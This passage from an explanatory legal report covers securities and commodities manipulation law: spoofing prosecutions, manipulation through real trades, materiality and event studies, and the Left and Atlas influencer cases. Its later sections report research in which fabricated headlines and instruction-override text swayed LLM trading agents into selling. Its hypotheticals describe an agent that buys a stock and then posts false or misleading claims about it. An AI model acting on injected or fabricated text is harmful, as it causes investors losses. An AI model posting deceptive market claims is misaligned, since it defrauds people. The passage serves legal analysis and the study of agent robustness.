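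The court upheld Coscia's convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year prison sentence. In 2021 it refused him a new trial, which he had sought partly on evidence that he was less of an outlier than the jury had heard. He had a fair point that fill-rate comparisons depend on which traders the expert picks, but it does not weaken the evidence of what he told Park. The jury could infer intent from the code because a person had asked for the decoy and chosen the cancelling conditions. Software that learned the same conditions in training would leave similar trading data without any such request.

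### The JPMorgan metals desk

The largest American spoofing cases involved people entering orders by hand. In September 2020, JPMorgan Chase admitted that traders on its precious-metals desk had placed orders they meant to cancel tens of thousands of times between 2008 and 2016, according to the Justice Department's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million*. Traders on another desk had done so thousands of times in US Treasury products. The $920 million included a CFTC civil penalty of about $436 million. Fortune (2020) reported that the case involved 15 traders and more than $300 million in losses to other market participants, and called the settlement the largest sanction ever for spoofing. Prosecutors agreed to defer two wire fraud charges against the bank for three years.

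Prosecutors then tried some of the traders. Michael Nowak had run the metals desk, and Gregg Smith had sat next to him in New York. In 2022 a jury in Chicago convicted both of fraud, attempted price manipulation and spoofing. It acquitted a salesman, Jeffrey Ruffo, and cleared all three men of racketeering, Banking Dive reported.

The evidence is set out in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025). A finance expert examined 100 trading episodes:

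| Trader | Fill rate of genuine orders | Fill rate of spoof orders |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |

The expert found the same pattern in the defendants' broader trading, which addresses the concern that a hundred selected episodes could give a distorted picture of eight years. The two defendants hardly disputed that their orders followed the pattern, but argued that innocent trading can look the same.

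The government had no code to examine, so it relied on testimony from colleagues. Three former traders who had admitted to spoofing testified that Smith did it regularly. One said Smith had told him that "size moves the market" and had complained when someone traded against an order he meant to cancel. Another said he had seen Smith throw his glasses at the screen when that happened, and that Nowak had coached the witness before a compliance review to remember that they had intended to trade every order. The jury still deliberated for a week and declared itself deadlocked before it convicted.

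Smith received two years in prison and Nowak a year and a day. A separate jury convicted a third trader, Christopher Jordan, of wire fraud, and he received six months. Jordan admitted spoofing and had told an FBI agent that he did it partly to outperform the algorithms. He said he had not thought it was wrong, but the trial judge kept that remark from the jury. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the judge because not knowing the law is no defense to wire fraud. Jordan's trading ended in August 2010, just after Congress passed the specific ban on spoofing, so his case also confirms that spoofing could be fraud without that ban.

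On appeal, Smith and Nowak argued that their intent to cancel was only conditional. They would have cancelled the large orders if the small order on the other side filled first, but until then anyone could have traded against the large orders. Every market maker cancels on some condition, so the argument has some force. The Seventh Circuit replied that intent counts when the trader places the order, and that waiting for the small order to fill is "the whole point of spoofing". The trial judge had told the jurors that they must find an unconditional purpose to cancel, and they had still convicted. A harder case would be a trader who was content for either order to fill. The court said that a person with a conditional intent to trade lacks the intent to cancel, which suggests that this trader would not be convicted.

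The opinion also describes the key question as whether the trader placed an order intending to cancel it "in order to manipulate the market". In 2013, the CFTC had expressly declined to interpret the ban as requiring a manipulative purpose. The difference did not matter for Smith and Nowak, whose fraud convictions required an intent to deceive anyway, but it could matter in a civil case based only on the ban.

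All three traders also argued that spoofing is not fraud, because the people who traded with them got the futures contracts they had agreed to buy or sell. The Seventh Circuit had already rejected similar arguments from Deutsche Bank traders in *United States of America v. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley* (2022) and from two other metals traders in *USA v. John Pacilio* (2023). It reasoned that placing an order implies an intention to trade, so a trader who privately intends to cancel the order deceives the market. The Supreme Court then ruled out the argument in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) by holding that a material lie that tricks someone into a deal can be wire fraud even if the victim suffers no net loss.

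Prosecutors do not always win on such evidence. In 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former UBS metals trader, of conspiracy despite testimony from a former colleague. In April 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued an interim order barring the brokerage Patel Wealth Advisors from the market over alleged spoofing in many shares. SEBI alleged that the firm placed large orders on one side of the market, traded on the other, and then cancelled the large orders.

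### Real trades meant to move a price

Spoofing involves an order that the trader does not want filled, but in open-market manipulation every order is genuine and trades. The complaint is only about the trader's motive, such as moving the price to increase the payout on another contract they hold.

Section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act can reach real trades whose only fault is their purpose, so the dispute is mostly about whether such trades can also be manipulative or deceptive devices under section 10(b).

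*United States v. Mulheren* (2d Cir. 1991) was an early case on whether buying stock solely to raise its price is a crime. In October 1985 the speculator Ivan Boesky wanted to sell a block of about 3.4 million Gulf & Western shares back to the company at $45, but the company would not pay more than the last market price, $44.75. Boesky told John Mulheren, another trader, that it would be great if the stock traded at $45. Mulheren said he understood, and bought 75,000 shares within minutes. The price reached $45 and Boesky sold, gaining an extra 25 cents a share, or $850,000. A jury convicted Mulheren, but the Second Circuit reversed. The court had misgivings about treating a purchase made solely to raise the price as a crime, and said the evidence that this was Mulheren's purpose was too weak in any case.

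Two appeals courts then required more than intent. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (3d Cir. 2001), a lender held notes it could exchange for shares, and the lower the share price, the more shares it received. It sold the shares short, meaning it sold borrowed shares. The Third Circuit held that even if the lender wanted the price to fall, this was manipulation only if the lender had also put inaccurate information into the market. In *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund* (2d Cir. 2007), which involved similar financing, the Second Circuit held that short selling was manipulation only if combined with something that created a false impression of supply and demand.

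Other courts have accepted intent alone, or something close to it. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit upheld sanctions on brokers who had propped up a share price with real bids and purchases. The judges saw the difficulty of relying on a trader's purpose, but thought Congress had meant it to be enough. *SEC v. Masri* (2007), decided by a New York trial judge, concerned an investor who had sold options that would cost him money if a share closed below $5. The SEC alleged that he bought the shares heavily just before the close on the day the options expired. The judge held that a real trade can be manipulative if the investor would not have made it without the intent to affect the price artificially.

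The Second Circuit moved in that direction in *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021). Investors had lost about $1.8 billion on notes that paid off when the stock market stayed calm. They alleged that Credit Suisse issued millions of extra notes, knowing that its own hedging would make them collapse on a volatile day and that it would profit. The court let the claim proceed and wrote that open-market trades can be manipulative when manipulative intent accompanies them. But it also referred to false signals to the market, as it had in *ATSI*, so both sides can cite the court on whether intent alone is enough.

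Judges have been less willing to infer manipulation from purpose in futures cases, where the older price-manipulation ban requires an artificial price. In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), the trading firm DRW bid for thinly traded interest-rate futures during the minutes when the exchange set the daily settlement price. That price determined what DRW received on contracts it already held. Judge Richard Sullivan found that DRW was willing to trade at its bids and thought the contracts were worth at least that much. He rejected the CFTC's claim that a price is artificial simply because a trader meant to affect it.

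The biggest case of this kind is the prosecution of Bill Hwang, whose firm Archegos Capital Management collapsed in March 2021. Archegos mostly held swaps, under which banks paid it the rise in a share's price, and the banks usually hedged by buying the shares. Its demand for swaps therefore pushed share prices up, which increased the value of its account and let it borrow more. Prosecutors charged that Hwang traded to raise prices, while the defense said the trades were legal. A jury convicted Hwang in July 2024, and the judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Hwang had also lied to the banks to get loans, so the verdict doesn't clearly show whether trading alone is enough to convict.

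Hwang appealed to the Second Circuit. Law360's *USA v. HWANG*, a running list of news about the case, includes no ruling on the appeal through December 2025. The Second Circuit decided a related civil suit in September 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025) describes that suit as a dispute about insider trading by the banks, which leaves the manipulation question open.

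In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg bought large amounts of MNGO, the token of the crypto trading platform Mango Markets, on several exchanges. The price rose more than tenfold, and Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million from the platform against the inflated value of a position there. In 2025 a judge threw out his convictions on the commodities counts because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, and on the wire fraud count for lack of a false statement. The ruling did not make the trading lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) pointed out that the judge did not excuse the token purchases on other exchanges just because the platform's code had allowed the loan. Those purchases had to be judged by their impact on the broader market.

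### When lawful and unlawful trades look the same

Critics object that intent cannot separate trades that are otherwise identical. Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued against open-market cases in a 1991 *Harvard Law Review* article. They thought one could define a manipulative real trade only by the trader's state of mind, and that courts would often misjudge this and frighten honest traders. They also argued that the practice is mostly self-defeating, since buying to raise a price means paying more and more, and selling afterwards pushes the price back down. The futures and securities industry associations raised a similar worry about spoofing in 2011, while the CFTC was drafting its guidance. They told the CFTC that without a requirement of manipulative intent, the new bans would cover legitimate practices that were "objectively indistinguishable" from the forbidden ones.

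The argument about intent would also rule out ordinary theft cases, which courts decide all the time. Taking someone else's umbrella from a stand is theft or an honest mistake depending on what the taker believed. The act looks the same either way, but the surrounding facts usually differ. An investigator can learn almost nothing from one cancelled bid, but a fill rate of 0.18 percent next to one of 79 percent, over many episodes, needs explaining.

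Law professor Steve Thel's 1994 article *$850,000 in Six Minutes* disputes the claim that manipulation defeats itself. A manipulator can lose money on shares and still profit overall if another contract gains more when their price moves. For example, the Indian regulator SEBI alleged in a July 2025 interim order that the trading firm Jane Street lost about 0.6 billion rupees on one day in January 2024 by buying and then selling Indian bank shares and futures, while it made about 7.3 billion rupees on options tied to an index of those shares. Jane Street denied manipulation, described its trading as ordinary arbitrage and appealed.

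When a trader has an outside position like that, investigators can ask whether the trade would have made sense without it. The answer will not always be clear, because a bank that has sold options may need to buy the shares near expiry to hedge, and its orders could look much like those in *Masri*. Investigators can then compare the size and timing of the purchases with what the hedge required. Mulheren's case was harder for the government because he had no stake of his own in the $45 price. He lost money on the shares, and the evidence of his purpose was little more than a short telephone conversation.

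## When posts count as manipulation

A spoofing case depends on what a trader implied by placing an order. When an agent posts, investigators have its actual words, so the case depends on what the words meant, whether they were true, and whether they mattered to anyone deciding to trade. Much of the American law on these points comes from suits against companies that misled their own shareholders, but it applies to anyone who writes about a security.

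Suppose an agent buys 100,000 shares in a small maker of medical devices at $2.00 each, then posts about the company from its operator's account. Any of the posts below might raise the price. The last column gives the likely treatment under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC rule on untrue and misleading statements.

| Post | Facts | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "This one is going to the moon" | Nobody can know | Puffery |
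| "We think it is worth $5" | The agent's own records value it at $1.80 | False opinion |
| "A hospital chain ordered 10,000 units" | There was no order | False statement of fact |
| "A hospital chain ordered 10,000 units" | The chain has since cancelled | Half-truth |
| "We are buying" | The agent has already entered an order to sell at $2.60 | Half-truth, but disputed |
| No post | The agent has read a public court filing that is bad for the company | Silence |

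### Facts, opinions and puffery

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable investor would rely on it, and courts usually dismiss claims that rest on it alone. But it doesn't protect false statements in the same post, such as an invented sales figure followed by "to the moon."

Opinions are harder to judge because a person can be sincere and wrong. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but the Court left investors three ways to sue over a stated opinion.

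Investors can show that the speaker did not hold the opinion, as with the $5 valuation in the table. They can also show that the opinion contains a false fact. "We think it is worth $5 because a hospital chain ordered 10,000 units" is false if there was no order. Finally, they can show that the speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. "Our analysis puts the value at $5" suggests that someone analyzed the company, so it misleads if the agent produced the number without looking at the accounts.

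*Omnicare* concerned registration statements, the documents that companies file before selling securities to the public. Appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

The sincerity test is hard to apply to an automated agent. A language model can generate "we think" when nobody at the operator has thought about the company. The phrase may be misleading, because readers assume that a person or firm holds the view. But it may be accurate enough if the software did produce the estimate in the post and readers know that software writes the posts. No appeals court appears to have decided this. Investigators will probably compare the post with the agent's saved reasoning, valuations and trades, much as they would compare an analyst's report with the analyst's emails.

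### Half-truths and silence

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required disclosure. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy, high-sulfur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to cap the sulfur in ships' fuel. Investors argued that SEC rules required the company to warn them, which it never did. The Court explained that clause (b) covers only omissions that make the speaker's own statements misleading. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who says nothing about eating a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells his parents only that he had dessert has told a half-truth.

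So the agent that read the court filing and posted nothing has not violated clause (b), though insider trading law could still apply if it had traded on confidential information. The agent that announced the hospital order is in a different position, because readers will assume the order still stands. This kind of half-truth is easy to produce in short posts, especially if the qualification is in a linked document that few people open.

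The Court did not decide whether pure silence can violate clauses (a) and (c), which cover fraudulent schemes and practices. It also did not say how closely a missing fact must relate to the words around it. That matters most for people who recommend a stock and don't mention that they are about to sell it.

### The link to trading

Section 10(b) covers deception only "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security, a phrase courts read broadly. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), the Second Circuit held that a company's press release could meet this requirement if it was likely to influence investors, even if the company did not trade. A public post that names a stock will nearly always meet that standard.

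It is less clear whether private messages count as manipulation. If a customer-service agent invents a product recall while answering a customer, and the customer publishes a screenshot, the share price may fall. But the operator could reasonably argue that the agent was addressing a customer with a broken device, not the investing public.

Some lies about trading have nothing to do with moving a market price. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the SEC sued two platforms that had promised AI-powered stock trading and allegedly took more than $15 million. According to the SEC, no trading took place on either platform. If so, the platforms defrauded their customers without giving anyone a false signal about a share.

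### What makes a statement material

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The mix includes what investors already know and who is speaking. A false report of a takeover is more likely to be material if it appears on the buyer's official account than on an anonymous account with few followers.

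*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended this test to Rule 10b-5 and dealt with events that may never happen. Basic denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger. It argued that talks do not matter to investors until the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and told judges to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude.

If the device maker's shares trade at $2.00 and a buyer might pay $3.00, talks with a 10 percent chance of success would add about 10 cents, or 5 percent, to the value of a share, which many investors would care about. Talks with a 1 percent chance would add one cent. The Court set no threshold and did not ask judges to do this calculation, but the arithmetic shows why even early talks can be material if the deal would transform the company.

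In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were not material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court declined to make statistical significance a requirement for materiality, because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence and a reasonable investor might too.

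### Testing whether a post moved the price

A price jump after a post is good evidence that investors considered the post important. Economists usually test for such a jump with an event study, estimating how much the share price would have moved without the post and checking whether the remaining movement is too large to be ordinary noise.

Return to the agent that bought 100,000 shares at $2.00. It posts the false news of the hospital order, the share closes up 30 percent at $2.60, and the agent sells there. Its gain is 100,000 × $0.60, or $60,000. The market rose 0.5 percent that day. The share's beta, which measures how strongly it usually moves with the market, is 1.2. Assume that the share has no upward or downward drift of its own, so that its expected return is beta times the market's. The abnormal return is then

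$$AR = 30\% - 1.2 \times 0.5\% = 29.4\%$$

The standard deviation, a measure of the share's typical daily movement after removing the market's effect, is 4 percent. Dividing by it gives the test statistic:

$$t = \frac{29.4\%}{4\%} = 7.35$$

Economists conventionally call a result significant at the 5 percent level if its test statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The statistic here is 7.35. The threshold corresponds to an abnormal move of about 7.8 percent, and the actual move was almost four times as large. Small companies' shares have far more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so a careful expert would also check how often this share had moved that much before, but a statistic of 7.35 is still hard to explain by chance.

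The test does not show why the price moved. If the company announced good earnings the same morning, a daily return cannot separate the effect of the earnings from that of the post. Minute-by-minute prices would help, particularly if the share price was flat until the post and jumped within seconds. The agent's own buying may also have raised the price, as may buying by other programs that were reacting only to the rise.

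The test cannot show whether the post was false or what anyone intended, and true good news would have produced the same number. It can also miss a material lie. If the share had risen 5 percent, the abnormal return would be 4.4 percent and the statistic only 1.1, yet investors who paid 5 percent too much would have a real complaint. A false post can also leave the price unchanged by hiding bad news that would otherwise have lowered it.

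Damages require a further estimate, because buyers on different days overpaid by different amounts. A San Francisco jury found that Elon Musk had misled Twitter's shareholders with tweets in 2022, when he was trying to get out of buying the company. The jurors then estimated how far his statements had pushed down the share price on each trading day over about five months, according to Securities Docket's *Jury Returns Split Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Trial*.

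### Undisclosed payments and plans to sell

Under section 17(b) of the Securities Act, even a true post can be unlawful if its author does not disclose being paid for it. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle SEC charges that she had promoted a crypto token on Instagram with an advertising hashtag but without disclosing her $250,000 fee. The SEC treated that token as a security, but many similar tokens would not be securities under the 2026 guidance.

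Whether people must disclose a plan to sell is more controversial. Scalping means buying an asset, recommending it to others, and selling as the price rises without telling them. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court held that an investment adviser had to disclose this practice to its clients. But advisers have a legal duty of loyalty to their clients, and most people who post about stocks have no clients. Enforcers instead accuse these people of telling half-truths. They argue that "we are buying" suggests the speaker believes the price will rise further, which is misleading if the speaker plans to sell within the hour.

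### The conviction of Andrew Left

The most important test of that argument so far is the trial of Andrew Left, who published recommendations under the name Citron Research. On June 1, 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him of running a securities fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud. It acquitted him on four counts, which concerned trades in four companies. Left made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California (*Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*).

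Left took a position before he posted, often with options that expired within five days. He also entered limit orders in advance to trade against his own recommendation, according to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*. In November 2018 he asked a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and told him to put together a case for Nvidia. Later that morning he bought options that would gain if Nvidia rose, and then tweeted that Citron was buying. "We see $165 before we see $120," he wrote, when the shares were at about $143.64. Less than two hours later, when the price had reached $150 to $151, about a third of the way to his target, he sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000.

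Testifying in his own defense, Left said, "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true," according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. Under *Omnicare* that would not be a complete answer, because a sincere opinion can still mislead by what it leaves out. Prosecutors did not need to prove that Nvidia was a bad investment. Their position, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, was that the core of the fraud was his concealment of how he intended to trade.

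Some of the evidence showed that Left had made plainly false statements. On CNBC, he said he had closed only a "small size" of his position in one company, when he had closed most of it earlier that day. His disclaimer, which said he might trade at any time, raises a harder question. Prosecutors argued that someone who knows he will sell should say so, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. The judge's instructions allowed the jury to treat his silence about the plan as a half-truth.

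Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objected that the instruction came from *Omnicare*, a case about a company's registration statement, whereas Citron had issued no securities and owed its Twitter readers no special duty. That objection seems weak, since Rule 10b-5(b) applies to "any person" and contains its own ban on misleading omissions. A harder question is how firm a plan to sell must be before a speaker has to mention it. Most investors would sell if a price jumped enough, and few could say in advance exactly when, but Left's waiting limit orders made his plan unusually definite.

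An automated agent's plan could be just as definite. If the software stores an instruction to sell at $2.60 and then posts "holding for the long term", its own timestamped records will show the contradiction. A short seller can rewrite a disclaimer, as Muddy Waters did by warning that it may close "possibly all" of its position after publishing. But an operator whose agent writes new posts every hour has to make sure that each one is consistent with the agent's planned trades.

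The judge set sentencing for August 31, 2026. The main count carries a maximum of 25 years, and Left indicated that he would appeal. Until an appeals court rules on the jury instruction, the verdict is a warning to commentators but does not bind other courts.

### The Atlas Trading prosecution

In December 2022 the Justice Department unsealed charges against eight people connected with Atlas Trading, an online community of stock traders. The defendants, including Edward Constantinescu and Perry "PJ" Matlock, together had nearly 2 million followers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers’ Pump-and-Dump Appeal*. Prosecutors allege that they bought shares, misled followers about their own positions and how high the price could go, and secretly sold for a total profit of $114 million.

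A Texas judge dismissed the charges in March 2024. According to Bloomberg Tax, he reasoned that followers had "surrendered their property to the stock market at market prices" and received what they bargained for. In his view, they had lost only accurate information, and the Supreme Court had held in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that the fraud statutes do not protect a right to information alone.

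The Fifth Circuit reversed in October 2025. In *United States v. Constantinescu*, Judge Engelhardt (2025) wrote that the indictment described a scheme to get followers to part with money, and that it did not matter whether the shares were worth the market price when the followers bought them. He relied on *Kousisis*, the 2025 decision that a lie can be fraud without a net loss to the victim. The followers' money also did not have to go directly to the defendants. This matters in pump-and-dump cases because buyers on an exchange rarely know whose shares they are getting.

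The law firm Quinn Emanuel criticized the decision for not explaining how courts should determine the "object" of a scheme. If influencers post mainly to gain subscribers but also own the stock, it is unclear whether taking their followers' money is an object of the scheme or a side effect. Repeatedly selling in secret right after posting would be strong evidence that it is an object.

The Fifth Circuit also did not decide whether any post was false or material, the questions this section began with, because the defendants conceded for the appeal that the indictment adequately alleged deception. Those questions are now the main points of dispute. Matlock, one of the defendants, argues in *Case Status*, a page he wrote in his own defense, that posts such as "holding" and "adding" describe the speaker, not the company, and that only false information about the company can be material.

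The argument has some support, since the leading materiality cases all involved facts about companies. But the test in *TSC* is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, and it isn't limited to facts about companies. Someone thinking of following a well-known trader into a thinly traded stock would want to know that the trader was selling it at that moment. Expressions of enthusiasm are different. According to Matlock, the government itself told the Fifth Circuit that a person who merely shouts that a stock is "worth a ton" and then sells would not face a felony charge.

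One defendant, Daniel Knight, pleaded guilty in March 2023. The case is back in the Texas trial court, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. Matlock wrote in April 2026 that it had a new judge and no trial date.

### False posts that moved whole markets

Pump-and-dump schemes usually involve small companies, but a false post from a trusted source can move an entire market. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate of $136 billion for the most famous case, the 2013 hack of the Associated Press.

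| Date | False post | Price move |
|---|---|---|
| April 23, 2013 | Explosions at the White House, from the hacked Associated Press account on Twitter | S&P 500 companies lost about $136 billion within three minutes, then recovered |
| January 9, 2024 | Approval of funds that hold bitcoin, from the SEC's hacked account on X | Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction |
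| April 7, 2025 | A 90-day pause in US tariffs for every country except China, from accounts on X | US shares gained roughly $2.4 trillion in about ten minutes, then lost most of it after the White House denied the report |

All three posts were plainly material, but manipulation law played little part in the response to them. The Syrian Electronic Army, which claimed the 2013 hack, seems to have wanted political attention rather than trading profits. US prosecutors later charged members with hacking and a terrorist hoax. Eric Council, who helped take over the SEC's account, received 14 months in prison in 2025 after pleading guilty to a conspiracy involving identity theft. The tariff headline seems to have started as a garbled account of a television interview, which is not fraud if the mistake was honest.

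Two of the false reports soon came close to being true. The SEC approved the bitcoin funds the next day, and the president paused most of the higher tariffs two days after the headline. These later events would not have excused a deliberate lie, since a court asks whether the statement was true when the speaker made it. But they do make the harm harder to measure, because someone who bought on the false news and held may have profited.

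### When software is the reader

Some of the sellers in 2013 were probably programs that scanned headlines for alarming words. Language-model agents read much more, and many treat what they read as evidence for a trade. Wang and Saxena tested how well such agents resist fabricated news, in roughly 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed the decision 62 percent of the time on average, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded only 14 percent of the time. The agents responded largely to surface signs of credibility. When the researchers removed those signs but kept the claim the same, some posts went from always working to never working.

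Most of these tests used a simple agent on a small, cheap model, so the percentages may not hold for a well-designed product. But the weakness does not seem confined to that model. A companion study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), gave three newer models a fake headline, and all three sold their whole position. The models did the same when given the fake press release that cost Emulex, a maker of networking equipment, $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The hoaxer had bet against the shares.

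The researchers then put 400 such agents into a simulated market, and a single fake headline caused a crash in every run. The simulation is close to a worst case, because the agents all sold at nearly the same time, each selling everything in one order. Still, a liar who once had to persuade thousands of people might now need only to change the output of a few widely used models.

Materiality depends on a reasonable investor, whom judges have always imagined as a person. If a fabricated press release would also have fooled a careful person, the use of software changes the materiality analysis little. The agent's owner never read the release, which could be a problem in a private suit because investors normally have to show that they relied on the lie. Under *Basic*, investors who bought or sold in an efficient market can ask the court to presume that they relied on the price and that the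 price reflected the lie. The presumption often fails for penny stocks, whose markets are rarely efficient. The owner would then have to argue that relying on a post through software is like relying on it through a human adviser. The SEC and prosecutors do not have to prove reliance at all.

Materiality is harder to judge when only software would have acted on the post. A careful person might ignore an unsourced claim, from an account created yesterday, that a chief executive is under arrest, but 400 agents might sell on it. The claim is arguably material because a reasonable investor cares about anything that will move the price, including trades by other people's software that doesn't check its sources. But this reasoning would make every rumor that moved a price material, and the requirement would no longer protect foolish talk that nobody should have taken seriously. A better approach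 might be to consider an investor who reasonably uses an agent, and ask what that agent could be expected to check. Courts have not developed that standard, and it would change as the software improves.

The criminal fraud statutes may offer a simpler route. Under *Neder v. United States* (1999), a lie is material if it can influence the decision-maker to whom it is directed. Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026), co-written by someone who helped prosecute the Atlas case, points out that this test concerns the speaker's actual audience rather than a hypothetical reasonable investor. Courts use the *Neder* test for wire fraud, but whether it also governs section 1348, the securities and commodities fraud statute, is unsettled. The Left verdict does not resolve the question because the jury instructions blended the *Neder* and reasonable-investor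 tests.

The article is about human followers, but its reasoning applies at least as well to software. Someone who words a post specifically to trigger trading agents has chosen an audience and knows what influences it. The defendant could argue that the decision-maker is the agent's owner, who never saw the post, but that argument seems weak if the owner had arranged to trade on whatever the agent concluded.

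### Whether a machine can be deceived

A defendant might argue that only a person can be deceived. English judges once took roughly that view. In a 1903 case, Mr Justice Buckley defined deceiving as inducing a man to believe that something false is true, which excludes machines because they have no beliefs. Under the Fraud Act 2006, however, a person can make a false representation to a system or device even if no human takes part. Germany has a separate offense of computer fraud because its ordinary fraud offense requires that a person be mistaken.

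The United States has no general rule of either kind for its main fraud statutes, but spoofing cases suggest that the objection is weak. Coscia's fraud conviction stood even though he had aimed his decoy orders at other traders' algorithms. The victims were the firms that ran those algorithms, which had decided in advance to let software act on what the order book showed, and Coscia made the order book misleading.

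Two crypto cases are often cited for the opposite view. In one, Avraham Eisenberg borrowed against a token whose price he had pushed up, and the judge overturned his wire fraud conviction for lack of a false statement. Mango Markets, the lending platform, had no rule that made the loan request dishonest, and its software valued his collateral as designed. The ruling is about falsity and does not establish that nobody can defraud a program. A platform with clear terms of use might have given prosecutors a much better case.

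The prosecution of the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno did involve something like a lie to a machine. On the Ethereum network, trading bots watch for large pending purchases, then buy just before them and sell just after, at the buyer's expense. Prosecutors alleged that in April 2023 the brothers planted purchases as bait, so that the bots committed about $25 million to thinly traded tokens. The brothers also ran some of the computers that add new blocks of transactions to the network. When one of these computers had its turn, they allegedly sent a false digital signature to the system that passes blocks along, which made it reveal the bots' pending trades. In an exchange that took about 12 seconds, they then rearranged the trades so that the bots bought the brothers' tokens and had nobody to sell them to.

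The defense said the brothers had outplayed predatory bots in a market where everyone uses code to try to beat everyone else. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors then asked for a second trial. A hung jury sets no precedent, and the jurors may have disagreed about what the signature meant or what the brothers intended.

A fake news post aimed at trading agents would be easier to prosecute than either case. A post announcing an arrest or a takeover has an ordinary meaning and is either true or false, so jurors would not have to work out what it implies, as they would with a loan request or a digital signature. The agent's owner also never agreed to trade under rules that let other people make up news.

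## How a person's intent is proved

A false post that moves a market may break few American rules if its author made an honest mistake. Suppose a fund manager owns shares in a small medical device maker. She falsely posts that a hospital chain has ordered 10,000 units, and sells when the price jumps. If she made up the order, she intended to deceive. If she copied the claim from an anonymous account that she knew had invented such orders before, she was reckless. If she misread a press release about another company with a similar name, she was probably only negligent.

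### From specific intent to negligence

| Mental state | What the enforcer must show | Rules that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific intent to create an artificial price | The trader aimed at a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand | Commodity Exchange Act 6(c)(3); price manipulation under 9(a)(2) |
| Purpose of inducing trades | The person wanted others to buy or sell in response | Exchange Act 9(a)(2) and 9(a)(4) |
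| Intent to deceive | The person meant others to believe something false | Wire fraud; securities and commodities fraud under section 1348 |
| Recklessness, or anything worse | An extreme departure from ordinary care, when the danger of misleading people was known or obvious | Exchange Act 10(b) and Securities Act 17(a)(1) in most courts; Rule 180.1 |
| Negligence, or anything worse | A failure to take reasonable care | Securities Act 17(a)(2) and (3) |

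The ordering is rough because a trader can want others to buy without lying to them. It also omits the spoofing ban's separate test of whether the trader intended to cancel a bid or offer.

In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that negligence alone does not violate section 10(b). Leston Nay, president of a Chicago brokerage, had persuaded customers to put money into escrow accounts that did not exist. The fraud came to light in 1968, when he killed himself and left a note calling the accounts "spurious". The customers sued the brokerage's auditor, Ernst & Ernst, accusing it of "inexcusable negligence" but not of deliberate fraud. They argued that a proper audit would have uncovered Nay's rule that nobody else could open his mail, even when he was away, and that this would have led to the discovery of the fraud.

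The Court ruled for the auditor. It read "manipulative", "device" and "contrivance" in section 10(b) as describing intentional conduct, and it defined scienter as a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. It also noted that Congress had attached procedural limits where it let investors sue over negligence. Investors could have avoided those limits if section 10(b) covered negligence too.

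Section 17(a) is worded differently, which mattered in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980). Two salesmen at a New York brokerage told investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, would start selling a small car within six weeks. Lawn-A-Mat had no such plans and was losing money. Its lawyer called the salesmen's supervisor, Aaron, twice to complain. Aaron promised that the false statements would stop, but all he did was tell one salesman about the complaint and ask him to contact the lawyer.

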